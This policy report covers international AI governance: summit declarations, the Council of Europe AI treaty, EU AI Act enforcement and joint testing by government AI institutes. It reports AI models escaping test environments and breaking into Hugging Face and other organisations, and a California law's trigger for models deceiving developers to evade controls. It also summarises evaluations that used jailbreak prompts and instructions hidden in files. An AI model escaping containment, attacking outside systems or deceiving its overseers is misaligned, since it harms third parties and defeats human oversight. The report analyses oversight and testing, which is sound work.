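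The complaint that the text neglected catastrophic risk came from outside government, and no government is on record as refusing to sign for that reason. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reports. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". An essay published by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade in developing countries, instead praises the summit for setting aside speculative long-term risks in favour of immediate ones. That view was easier to defend in early 2025 than it is now. Governments had named hacking by frontier models as a risk at Bletchley, and it was no longer speculative by April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview beat AISI's first test network.

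### New Delhi: everybody signs

The United States and Britain did sign in New Delhi. The official list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the declaration includes both countries, the rest of the G7, China and Russia.

Reports of the total vary, mostly because the list grew. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as posted on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, has 89 entries. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the ministry's list to 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Some accounts give 92 as the number of countries, which counts the EU and the fund twice. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. South Africa, which was not among the 28, is also absent.

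Russia and Ukraine signed the same text, and so did Israel and Iran. Its wording helps explain how India brought together such an odd coalition.

The declaration consists mainly of references to other documents, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on training workers. The signatories "take note" of such documents six times, which in diplomatic usage means they acknowledge that the documents exist. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "non-binding" three times. The words "safety", "risk", "frontier" and "governance" don't appear.

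The New Delhi text also omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were in the title of the Paris statement, although India cared about both subjects. It covers inclusion by referring to "access" and benefits for "all sections of society". It covers the environment by referring to "energy efficient AI systems", which any government can support to save money on electricity.

It is unclear how much of this India gave up under pressure. The consultancy DGA Group, in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), says that negotiators appear to have softened some provisions. Its examples are the absence from the declaration of "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's own speech, and the renaming of a proposed "AI Safety Commons", a shared library of testing tools, as the "Trusted AI Commons". The renaming is well supported, since Singh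 and colleagues also record that an Indian-led working group had proposed the library under its original name. The missing word is weaker evidence, since it may never have been in a draft.

Any softening of the text happened before the delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated on 10 February, already has the "Trusted" name and does not mention safety. It differs from the final text only in a few spelling and grammar corrections and the blank space for signatories. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports that India delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, so the governments that signed during that day accepted wording that others had settled.

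The American position had, if anything, hardened since Paris. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories*. The US could still sign the declaration because it involved no governance. It also signed a separate statement with India promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in Free Malaysia Today that American support showed the agenda to be "AI-industry approved".

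Britain's signature is harder to explain. In 2025 it refused to sign the Paris text on the grounds that it contained too little on national security and global governance. The New Delhi declaration has one paragraph on the security of AI systems and nothing on national security or governance. If those were Britain's real objections, it should have refused again. The obvious difference is that this time the US signed too. That doesn't prove Britain was following the US in Paris, and Britain may also have wanted to please India, but its signature in New Delhi is hard to reconcile with the explanation ministers gave for refusing in Paris.

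The EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from some accompanying initiatives, which it thought duplicated work at the UN, DGA Group writes.

The summit's clearest product again came from companies. Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to test models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. Neither commitment includes a threshold or a promise to stop, though Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as "a pair of safety commitments".

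### How the language on frontier risk changed

Singh and colleagues counted the references to AI safety in the four main texts, and their count is in the last column.

| Summit | Signatories of the main text | On the dangers of advanced AI | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | 15 |
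| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support for safety institutes; in a separate text, ministers promise shared risk thresholds | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries and regional bodies | Very little; AI should be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy" | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | "Potential security aspects" | 0 |

Counting words is a crude method, since a government can repeat "safety" without promising anything, but the wording around it changed too. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The later sentence has almost the same structure, but it replaces "risks" with "security aspects", omits the reference to actions,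 and no longer describes the work as urgent.

Singh and colleagues see the discussion as having "gradually matured" from existential threats towards AI that people can trust and use. That reading is defensible for hospitals and schools, but it fits less well with developments in frontier models. According to DGA Group, experts at side events in New Delhi talked a great deal about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while political and industry leaders largely left those subjects out of their public discussions.

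### Is the guest list to blame?

One explanation for the decline is that the summits got too big. Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people from about 30 countries, mostly ones with advanced AI industries. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and CSIS argues that this made consensus much harder, though it helped Macron to attract investment. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, compares the Paris event to the annual UN climate conferences, which nearly every country attends. More than 300,000 people registered for New Delhi. Every additional signatory has its own objections to the wording, so the final text contains only what all of them will accept.

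The change of government in Washington explains more of the decline than the number of participants does, although New Delhi fits the argument about size well. The two countries that refused to sign in Paris both belonged to the group of ten that had agreed on testing at Bletchley and on the declaration at Seoul. The larger Bletchley group, which included China, India and Saudi Arabia, had accepted the word "catastrophic" without apparent difficulty. At Evian, the G7 produced no declaration on frontier AI even with only seven members.

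A narrow text also has a legitimacy problem. Singh and colleagues argue that countries that will use AI but don't build it should not have to live under rules designed by the countries that do, especially if those rules help keep the technology concentrated where it is. Safeguards that work in English can also fail in other languages, and a group of ten mostly rich countries may be slow to notice. The summit with the widest guest list produced the promise of better testing in neglected languages, and such testing is useful for safety even if it isn't labelled as safety work.

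But a declaration needs some content to be legitimate. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research lab, complains that the New Delhi principles lacked any means of holding anyone to account, and hopes that a new UN dialogue on AI will provide that accountability. DGA Group found no concrete progress in New Delhi on standards, benchmarks or evaluations apart from the Trusted AI Commons, which had not yet opened to the public when the summit ended.

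Bletchley's two circles were a reasonable answer to this dilemma, because everyone could agree on the problem while the governments able to test models went ahead with testing. Britain's conduct in Paris also supports this approach, since it refused to sign the general statement but signed the narrower agreement on cybersecurity.

Some European officials had lost patience with the format by then, and told CSIS that they were considering asking for the summits to end. Switzerland is still due to host the next one, in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after that. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Swiss start a discussion about an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that would audit AI models for countries unable to afford their own tests. Most of the models worth auditing are American, so the laboratory would need the cooperation of American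 companies and probably of the US government, which has just publicly rejected global governance of AI.

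## Aligning law: the Council of Europe treaty and the EU–US technology council

Outside the summits, the Council of Europe wrote a binding treaty on AI, and the European Union and the United States tried to keep their separate rules compatible through a joint council on trade and technology. Neither effort has produced a common rule for frontier models. The treaty still lacks most of the ratifications it needs, and the joint council has stopped meeting. Meanwhile, the EU has begun to enforce its own AI law.

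### A treaty about human rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Several non-European countries helped negotiate it, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

If a welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who gets a disability benefit, a state that has joined the Convention must ensure that the office documents the system, that a rejected applicant can learn enough to contest the decision, and that there is an authority to complain to. The state must also have measures to find and reduce the risks of such systems, including testing before first use "where appropriate", and must consider whether to ban some uses. An independent body must oversee compliance, and the government must report on its progress within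 two years of joining.

The Convention offers much less on frontier models. If any article covers a rule that developers must protect their model weights, it is Article 12, under which each state agrees to take, "as appropriate", measures to promote the reliability of AI systems. These measures "could include" requirements on quality and security, so a state with no rule on model theft could argue that it complies. The Convention sets up no court to decide such disputes, and leaves the parties to resolve them by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose.

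The Convention also gives states a choice about private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. A state must apply the Convention to its own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must declare whether it will apply the same principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. This choice is a compromise, since the United States wanted the treaty to cover companies only where a country opted in. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova traces the treatment of public and private bodies to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. SecurityWeek complained that the treaty restrains private industry less than public authorities.

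How far the Convention's obligations extend to companies depends on what each party declares. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, records three declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, and so will the EU, through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The Convention doesn't list such measures and requires only that they fit its purpose, so a government could try to argue that a voluntary code is enough.

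The exemption for national security is wider. A state does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. The Convention would therefore place no obligations on an intelligence agency that used a frontier model to break into foreign networks, even though governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity as a special concern.

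The Convention also excludes systems still in research and development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception matters more than it seemed to in 2024, because in 2026 models under test at American laboratories broke into other organisations' computers.

### One ratification out of five

To enter into force, the Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification.

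That one came from the EU on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. So the Convention needs four more ratifications, including three from member states. No EU country has signed in its own name. Fifteen other Council member states have signed and could ratify, including Britain, Switzerland, Ukraine, Andorra and San Marino. If enough of them did so before the end of 2026, the Convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

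A publicity card from the Council of Europe lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is right only if the EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy. Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States signed for themselves. Canada and Japan did so in February 2025, on the day Vance spoke to the Paris summit about excessive regulation. The United States had signed in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency. Signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty's obligations, and the Trump administration, which "totally" rejects global governance of AI, is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the treaty.

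Even full ratification would change little in the EU, because the AI Act already meets the treaty's requirements there. The European Commission (2025) made the same point when it proposed that the EU join, and attached a draft declaration naming the Act as the means of carrying out the treaty. The Convention may be more valuable as a framework that the parties can supplement with further agreements on specific subjects. One of those could cover frontier models, and Britain, Canada and Japan have already signed the Convention. But the parties can't hold their first conference until enough signatories have ratified it.

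### The roadmap and its glossary

The EU and US set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy before their rules diverged. The *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) records that two members of Biden's cabinet and two executive vice presidents of the European Commission chaired the council. Its plan for AI, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), is dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

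The two sides set up three expert groups. One worked on shared definitions of words such as "risk", "harm" and "risk threshold". Another looked for international standards that both sides could support, and for tools to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy. The third was to track AI risks and incidents and to develop tests usable on both sides of the Atlantic. In the longer term, the two sides planned a public collection of metrics and methods.

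Definitions are a sensible place to start because a common test depends on them. If an American laboratory reports that a model poses an "acceptable risk", meaning risk to the company that uses it, a European regulator concerned with risk to the public learns very little and would have to repeat the test.

In the roadmap, the two sides acknowledged that they might differ over who should assess risks, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation against voluntary measures. The EU had a draft law, while the US had a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, its standards agency. The roadmap described this framework as "not a compliance mechanism". Officials from NIST and the Commission told a public meeting that both sides would keep "full autonomy" and that the council "will not produce standards", according to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology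 Council's report of the meeting, *TTC Working Group 1* (2023).

The experts did produce a glossary of 65 agreed terms, which they published in May 2023, when ministers met in Sweden and, as IEU Monitoring reports, presented the first results of the expert groups' work. In the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *U.S. EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), the ministers also decided to give special emphasis to generative AI, which produces text and images. An expanded glossary followed in April 2024, at a meeting in Leuven, Belgium.

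The council last met in Leuven. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his administration has not revived it. The council had no founding treaty, so it could lapse without a formal withdrawal when nobody arranged another meeting.

Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had required developers to report safety test results to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act has a similar threshold, ten times lower at 10²⁵. Both sides had therefore used training compute to identify frontier models and asked developers for test results. Agreeing a common threshold would have been a fairly ordinary negotiation, but the revocation removed the US threshold.

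### What European law asks of frontier developers

The AI Act makes every provider of a general-purpose model document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or society at large. Its provider has four more duties. It must:

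- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity.

These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a company to reduce risks and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

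The Act states these duties briefly, and a code of practice supplies the detail. The code was drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this in their own way. Its chapter on safety and security requires a written risk framework with defined risk levels, and covers insider threats and the protection of unreleased weights in some detail. This makes it closer to the sample clauses on model theft than anything in the Hiroshima code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

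Under the Act, companies may rely on the code until there is a harmonised standard. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write a set of standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, partly because companies still had no standards to work from.

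The delay matters less for frontier models because the Commission's 2023 request was about high-risk systems. Even when finished, the late standards would not cover the duties of frontier developers. ETSI has published a standard on securing AI, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity. European law for the most capable models relies on a voluntary code that at least one large developer has declined to sign.

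International standards can't easily give the EU and the US a common text, although the two agreed in their roadmap to base their rules on such standards where appropriate. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for managing AI, is largely about how an organisation handles risks to its own objectives, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. So the European committees have had to write much of their material afresh, which takes longer and gives American companies another document to comply with.

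### Washington's case against the rules

American officials had complained about European digital regulation for years, but under Trump the complaint became part of trade policy. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice. In a joint statement on trade that August, the two sides promised to address unjustified digital trade barriers but did not agree which barriers were unjustified. In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told EU ministers in Brussels that they would have to rebalance their digital rules if they wanted relief from steel and aluminium tariffs.

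Most of the American anger concerned two other laws, on online content and on the market power of large platforms. Few of the public threats mentioned the AI Act's duties for frontier models. The dispute still complicates negotiations on a common AI standard, because US officials now see any European proposal that resembles the Act as a request to accept a trade barrier.

The Commission maintained that it would not bargain over its laws. But it proposed delaying the high-risk rules only days before Lutnick's visit, and critics concluded that it was giving in to American pressure. European companies had also been asking for a delay, however, and the missing standards were a real problem. The proposal also left the four duties of frontier developers in place, which would be surprising if its purpose had been to placate American laboratories.

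### The first enforcement cases

In the summer of 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and two AI companies disclosed incidents where it could use them. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

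The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October its AI Office was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents, but the office judged these documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

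On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open a formal investigation into both companies, possibly that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could slip to January. Publicly, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Whether it has a case is uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers escaped models at all. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far.

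The Commission could also argue that the exemption doesn't apply, because it excludes tests in "real world conditions" and the break-ins reached Hugging Face's actual servers. But the Act's definition of such a test implies a planned trial, and nobody planned these break-ins. Although the Convention is otherwise much weaker, its wording suits this case better, because its exception depends on whether a test could do harm, not on whether anyone meant to run it outside the laboratory. The wording is still imperfect, though, since the harm must be to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

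### Reporting one incident under two laws

A hypothetical developer in San Francisco discovers on 1 March that a model it was testing has broken into another company's servers and copied customer records. Nobody has been hurt. The developer sells its models in Europe, has signed the EU's code of practice, and is large enough to fall under California's SB 53.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Under the Act, an incident that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test for that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
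| Deadline | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 5 days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an imminent emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |

In Europe, the developer would probably send a first report to the AI Office by 6 March. The break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, and copying the records may also have breached data protection law, which would bring the incident under the Act itself. A cautious lawyer would file the report despite doubting that the Act applies to a test.

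Under California's SB 53, the developer may not have to report anything. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, the developer would have to report only if the model deceived it to get past its controls, and if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the law, such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The deadline for that report would be 16 March. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a 72-hour deadline.

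Congress has not created a matching federal duty for frontier developers, though more general rules may apply, such as the requirement that listed companies tell investors about important cyber incidents. The company could therefore be legally required to tell officials in Brussels about the break-in within a week, while officials in Sacramento and Washington might learn of it only from the news or if the company chose to tell them.

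Real cases have also left it unclear when the EU AI Act requires an incident report. OpenAI filed a serious incident report in the EU over the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that later ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that after a later security incident, known as RubyGems, OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but filed no formal report. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

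The expert groups on definitions and incidents could have worked on this kind of problem. The two sides could share an incident form without the United States adopting the AI Act or the EU weakening it, but they would need to agree on what counts as an incident, when the reporting period begins, and which details to include. California's SB 53 offers a model, since it lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, although it has no such provision for a European rule.

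### Does binding law help or hinder a common standard?

Supporters of the European approach can point to the aftermath of the summer's incidents. The Hiroshima framework gave no one the power to question OpenAI's answers, while the AI Office could demand more than the companies had volunteered, backed by the threat of a fine. The law also applies to any company that sells its models in the EU, wherever it is based, so the Commission didn't need Washington's agreement to ask American laboratories how they contain their models.

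The AI Act and SB 53 are both binding, but the Act is broader, has far larger penalties (they are at most $1 million per violation under SB 53), and is the only rule for frontier models that applies across several democracies.

The opposing argument is that the Act has left the EU no room to negotiate. When the G7 discusses a common rule, the EU can't accept one that conflicts with its own legislation, and the United States won't accept one that looks like a copy of EU law. Before the Act, the two sides could at least write a glossary together. The law also takes years to amend, while AI models change every few months. Other countries may hesitate to copy duties that the EU has yet to define in a standard.

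This explanation is partly right, but the timing suggests it is not the main one. The EU and the US were still expanding their glossary in April 2024, a month after the European Parliament had approved the Act. The work stopped when the American government changed. The current administration has also rejected global governance in general, so a softer European law would probably not have brought it back to the talks. Some details of the Act do get in the way, such as the separate incident reports, but governments could fix much of that without agreeing on how strict the law should be.

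Developers have started to align some of the rules themselves. Both the EU's code and SB 53 require a large developer to write down how it assesses severe risks and protects its model weights, so a company has good reason to prepare one set of practices that satisfies both. American laboratories may therefore end up following a nearly common standard. That would depend on the European rules holding up in their first test. If the research exemption covers escapes like the two in the summer, the Act will apply least to the stage of development at which they occurred.

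## The network of government AI testing institutes

The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but the value of these evaluations depends on the quality of the tests. The AI institutes work mainly on designing good tests, and their researchers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist misuse. The institutes advise ministers and publish many of their findings, but most have no regulatory powers.

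Ten governments can agree that an AI model should not help criminals break into computers and still disagree about whether a particular model would. Suppose the British institute reports that a model completed an attack in three of ten attempts, while the Japanese institute reports no successes. The Japanese team may have given the model less time or left its safeguards on. Until the two institutes can rule out such differences, neither government can rely on the other's result. They also can't set a common pass mark, because the same score would mean different things at each institute.

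### From San Francisco to San Diego

Institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy take part only through the EU.

In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members called themselves technical organisations and set four priorities: research, common testing practices, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement qualifies each priority with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". In *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*, Jackson (2024) reports that the launch also brought more than $11 million in funding, but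 for research into AI-generated content, not for the Network's budget.

The network launched two weeks after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Within days, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, reported concerns about the future of the American institute. The institute survived, but it, its British counterpart and the network all dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

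The UK government says in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The announcement is mostly about public trust and the adoption of AI. It doesn't contain the word "risk", and "safety" appears only in the old name, although the founding members had wanted to help governments understand risks and "minimize harm".

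More likely, the members wanted a name the Trump administration could accept. The American institute is not listed as a participant in either of the joint tests that the Network published in 2025. After the name changed, the US standards agency, NIST, published the Network's next text, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, on its own website. The order of events doesn't prove that the new name mattered, but Washington was still willing to cooperate on measurement.

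### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in a pilot before the San Francisco meeting, using one of Meta's open Llama models. The network treated the pilot as a proof of concept from which members could compare their approaches to testing.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in the week of the February 2025 summit. They tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, copyright violations or finding private information.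 Others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. An AI model graded the answers, then people who knew each language graded them again.

Human graders judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other's 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the models had the most difficulty resisting attempts to trick them.

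Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing set-ups. In Singapore's run, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the trick prompts in Japanese. In Japan's run, one model resisted the tricks 36.3 percent of the time. Vij and colleagues label the models differently for the two runs, which makes it hard to tell whether the gap comes from the set-up, the grading or the models themselves.

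The choice of grader affected the results. Japan's team compared human and AI grading of 400 answers that one model gave in Japanese to a standard set of harmful requests. People judged 81 of the answers unacceptable, but the AI grader rejected only 41, all of which people had also rejected. People therefore accepted about 80 percent of the answers, while the AI grader accepted about 90 percent. If governments had set a pass mark of 85 percent, the model would have failed under human grading and passed under AI grading. Across the exercise, the AI grader often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

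Some differences between countries remain even when testers use identical settings. One prompt relied on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* still being in copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that its copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Refusing the prompt in Canada would therefore have been a mistake rather than a sign of good safeguards.

In July 2025, when members met in Vancouver, the Network published an exercise on AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as for the language tests. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two unnamed models used simulated tools to work through 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, the agent had an innocent job but came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file.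 The larger model behaved safely in about 46 percent of tasks on average, and the smaller one in 23 percent. The two AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the language.

Even passing results were hard to interpret. On the tasks about sensitive information, the smaller model was 8 percentage points safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was worse at carrying out malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

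The teams also sometimes reported different numbers for the same test. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1 percent in the Canadian chapter and 60 percent in the French one.

### One hacking test, run many ways

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the other part of the agent exercise, which tested hacking. They gave two open models, E and F, puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text, usually by exploiting a security flaw. The Intercode set has 79 puzzles, and the harder Cybench set has 40. The American institute took no part, but the testers used its version of Cybench.

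The three teams first ran the tests with the same settings: ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and tools for running commands and code. They then varied one setting at a time.

| What the testers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Added instructions to reason step by step | On Intercode, Model E's success rate fell from 67.5 percent to about 62 percent. Model F's fell from 56.5 percent to 55.6 or 50.8 percent, depending on the wording |
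| Removed the tool for running Python code | Success fell slightly. On Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens and Model F 120 times as many |
| Doubled the token budget | Almost no additional successes |
| Raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39 percent between the lowest and highest settings. Model F was much less sensitive |
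| Switched from Intercode to Cybench | Model E's success rate fell from 67.5 to 10.5 percent, and Model F's from 56.5 to 8.2 percent |

When Seah and colleagues put all the variations into one statistical model, they found no significant effect from the prompts or from removing a single tool. This was despite a five-point drop that looked like a clear effect of prompt wording. The agents mostly worked around the missing tool, for example by starting Python from the command line. The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any setting, so an institute that reports only "success at hacking tasks" leaves out the most important detail, which is the puzzles it used.

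The temperature result shows how two teams could follow the same instructions and still run different tests. Model F had additional settings that limited how unusual its word choices could be, and Model E didn't, so the same temperature allowed much more variation in Model E's word choices. In their closing list of findings, Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F, which contradicts their own results, so an institute that relied on the list would adjust the wrong model.

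Faults in the test itself also affected the scores. In one Intercode task, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually called "encrypt.py". That mistake caused four of the ten attempts at the task to fail, though it lowered a model's overall score, based on 790 attempts, by at most about half a percentage point. Missing files, failed connections and similar problems turned up in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's, although a more capable agent could probably have worked around them.

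In the exercise, extra tokens did not help the models tested, but Seah and colleagues warned that a low token limit might hide what more capable models could do. By the summer of 2026, AISI was reporting that raising compute limits changed both agents' measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

### What the Network published in 2026

In February the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a list of agreed practices and open questions. Its first full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. The Network's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading.

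Much of the advice addresses problems that the joint tests exposed. Evaluators should record the exact version of the model, the company serving it, the prompts, the temperature and whether safeguards were on. They should check an AI grader against human judgements on a sample of answers, and run several trials of each question.

The guidance also says that evaluators should always grade different models' answers by the same criteria, but don't always have to use the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is. When evaluators want to find out what a model is capable of, they can therefore tune the prompts for each model, as long as they keep the questions used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the score.

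The guidance does not cover the tests that matter most for frontier security: tests of agents (including AISI's simulated company networks), attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results, although the founding members had named this among their priorities. Two institutes that follow the guidance should get comparable scores, but it sets no threshold for which scores are too dangerous. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), further guidance will give particular attention to agents.

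### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Some of the closest cooperation happens outside the Network. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to make their testing compatible, and ran several joint exercises before the Network first met. The Korean and Singaporean institutes tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes. In June 2026 Britain and Germany, which has no seat of its own in the Network, issued a joint statement on advanced AI.

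Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards:** The two governments will work on compatible standards for AI security, and identify priorities for common international ones.
- **Information:** They will share more about AI security problems, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports where appropriate.
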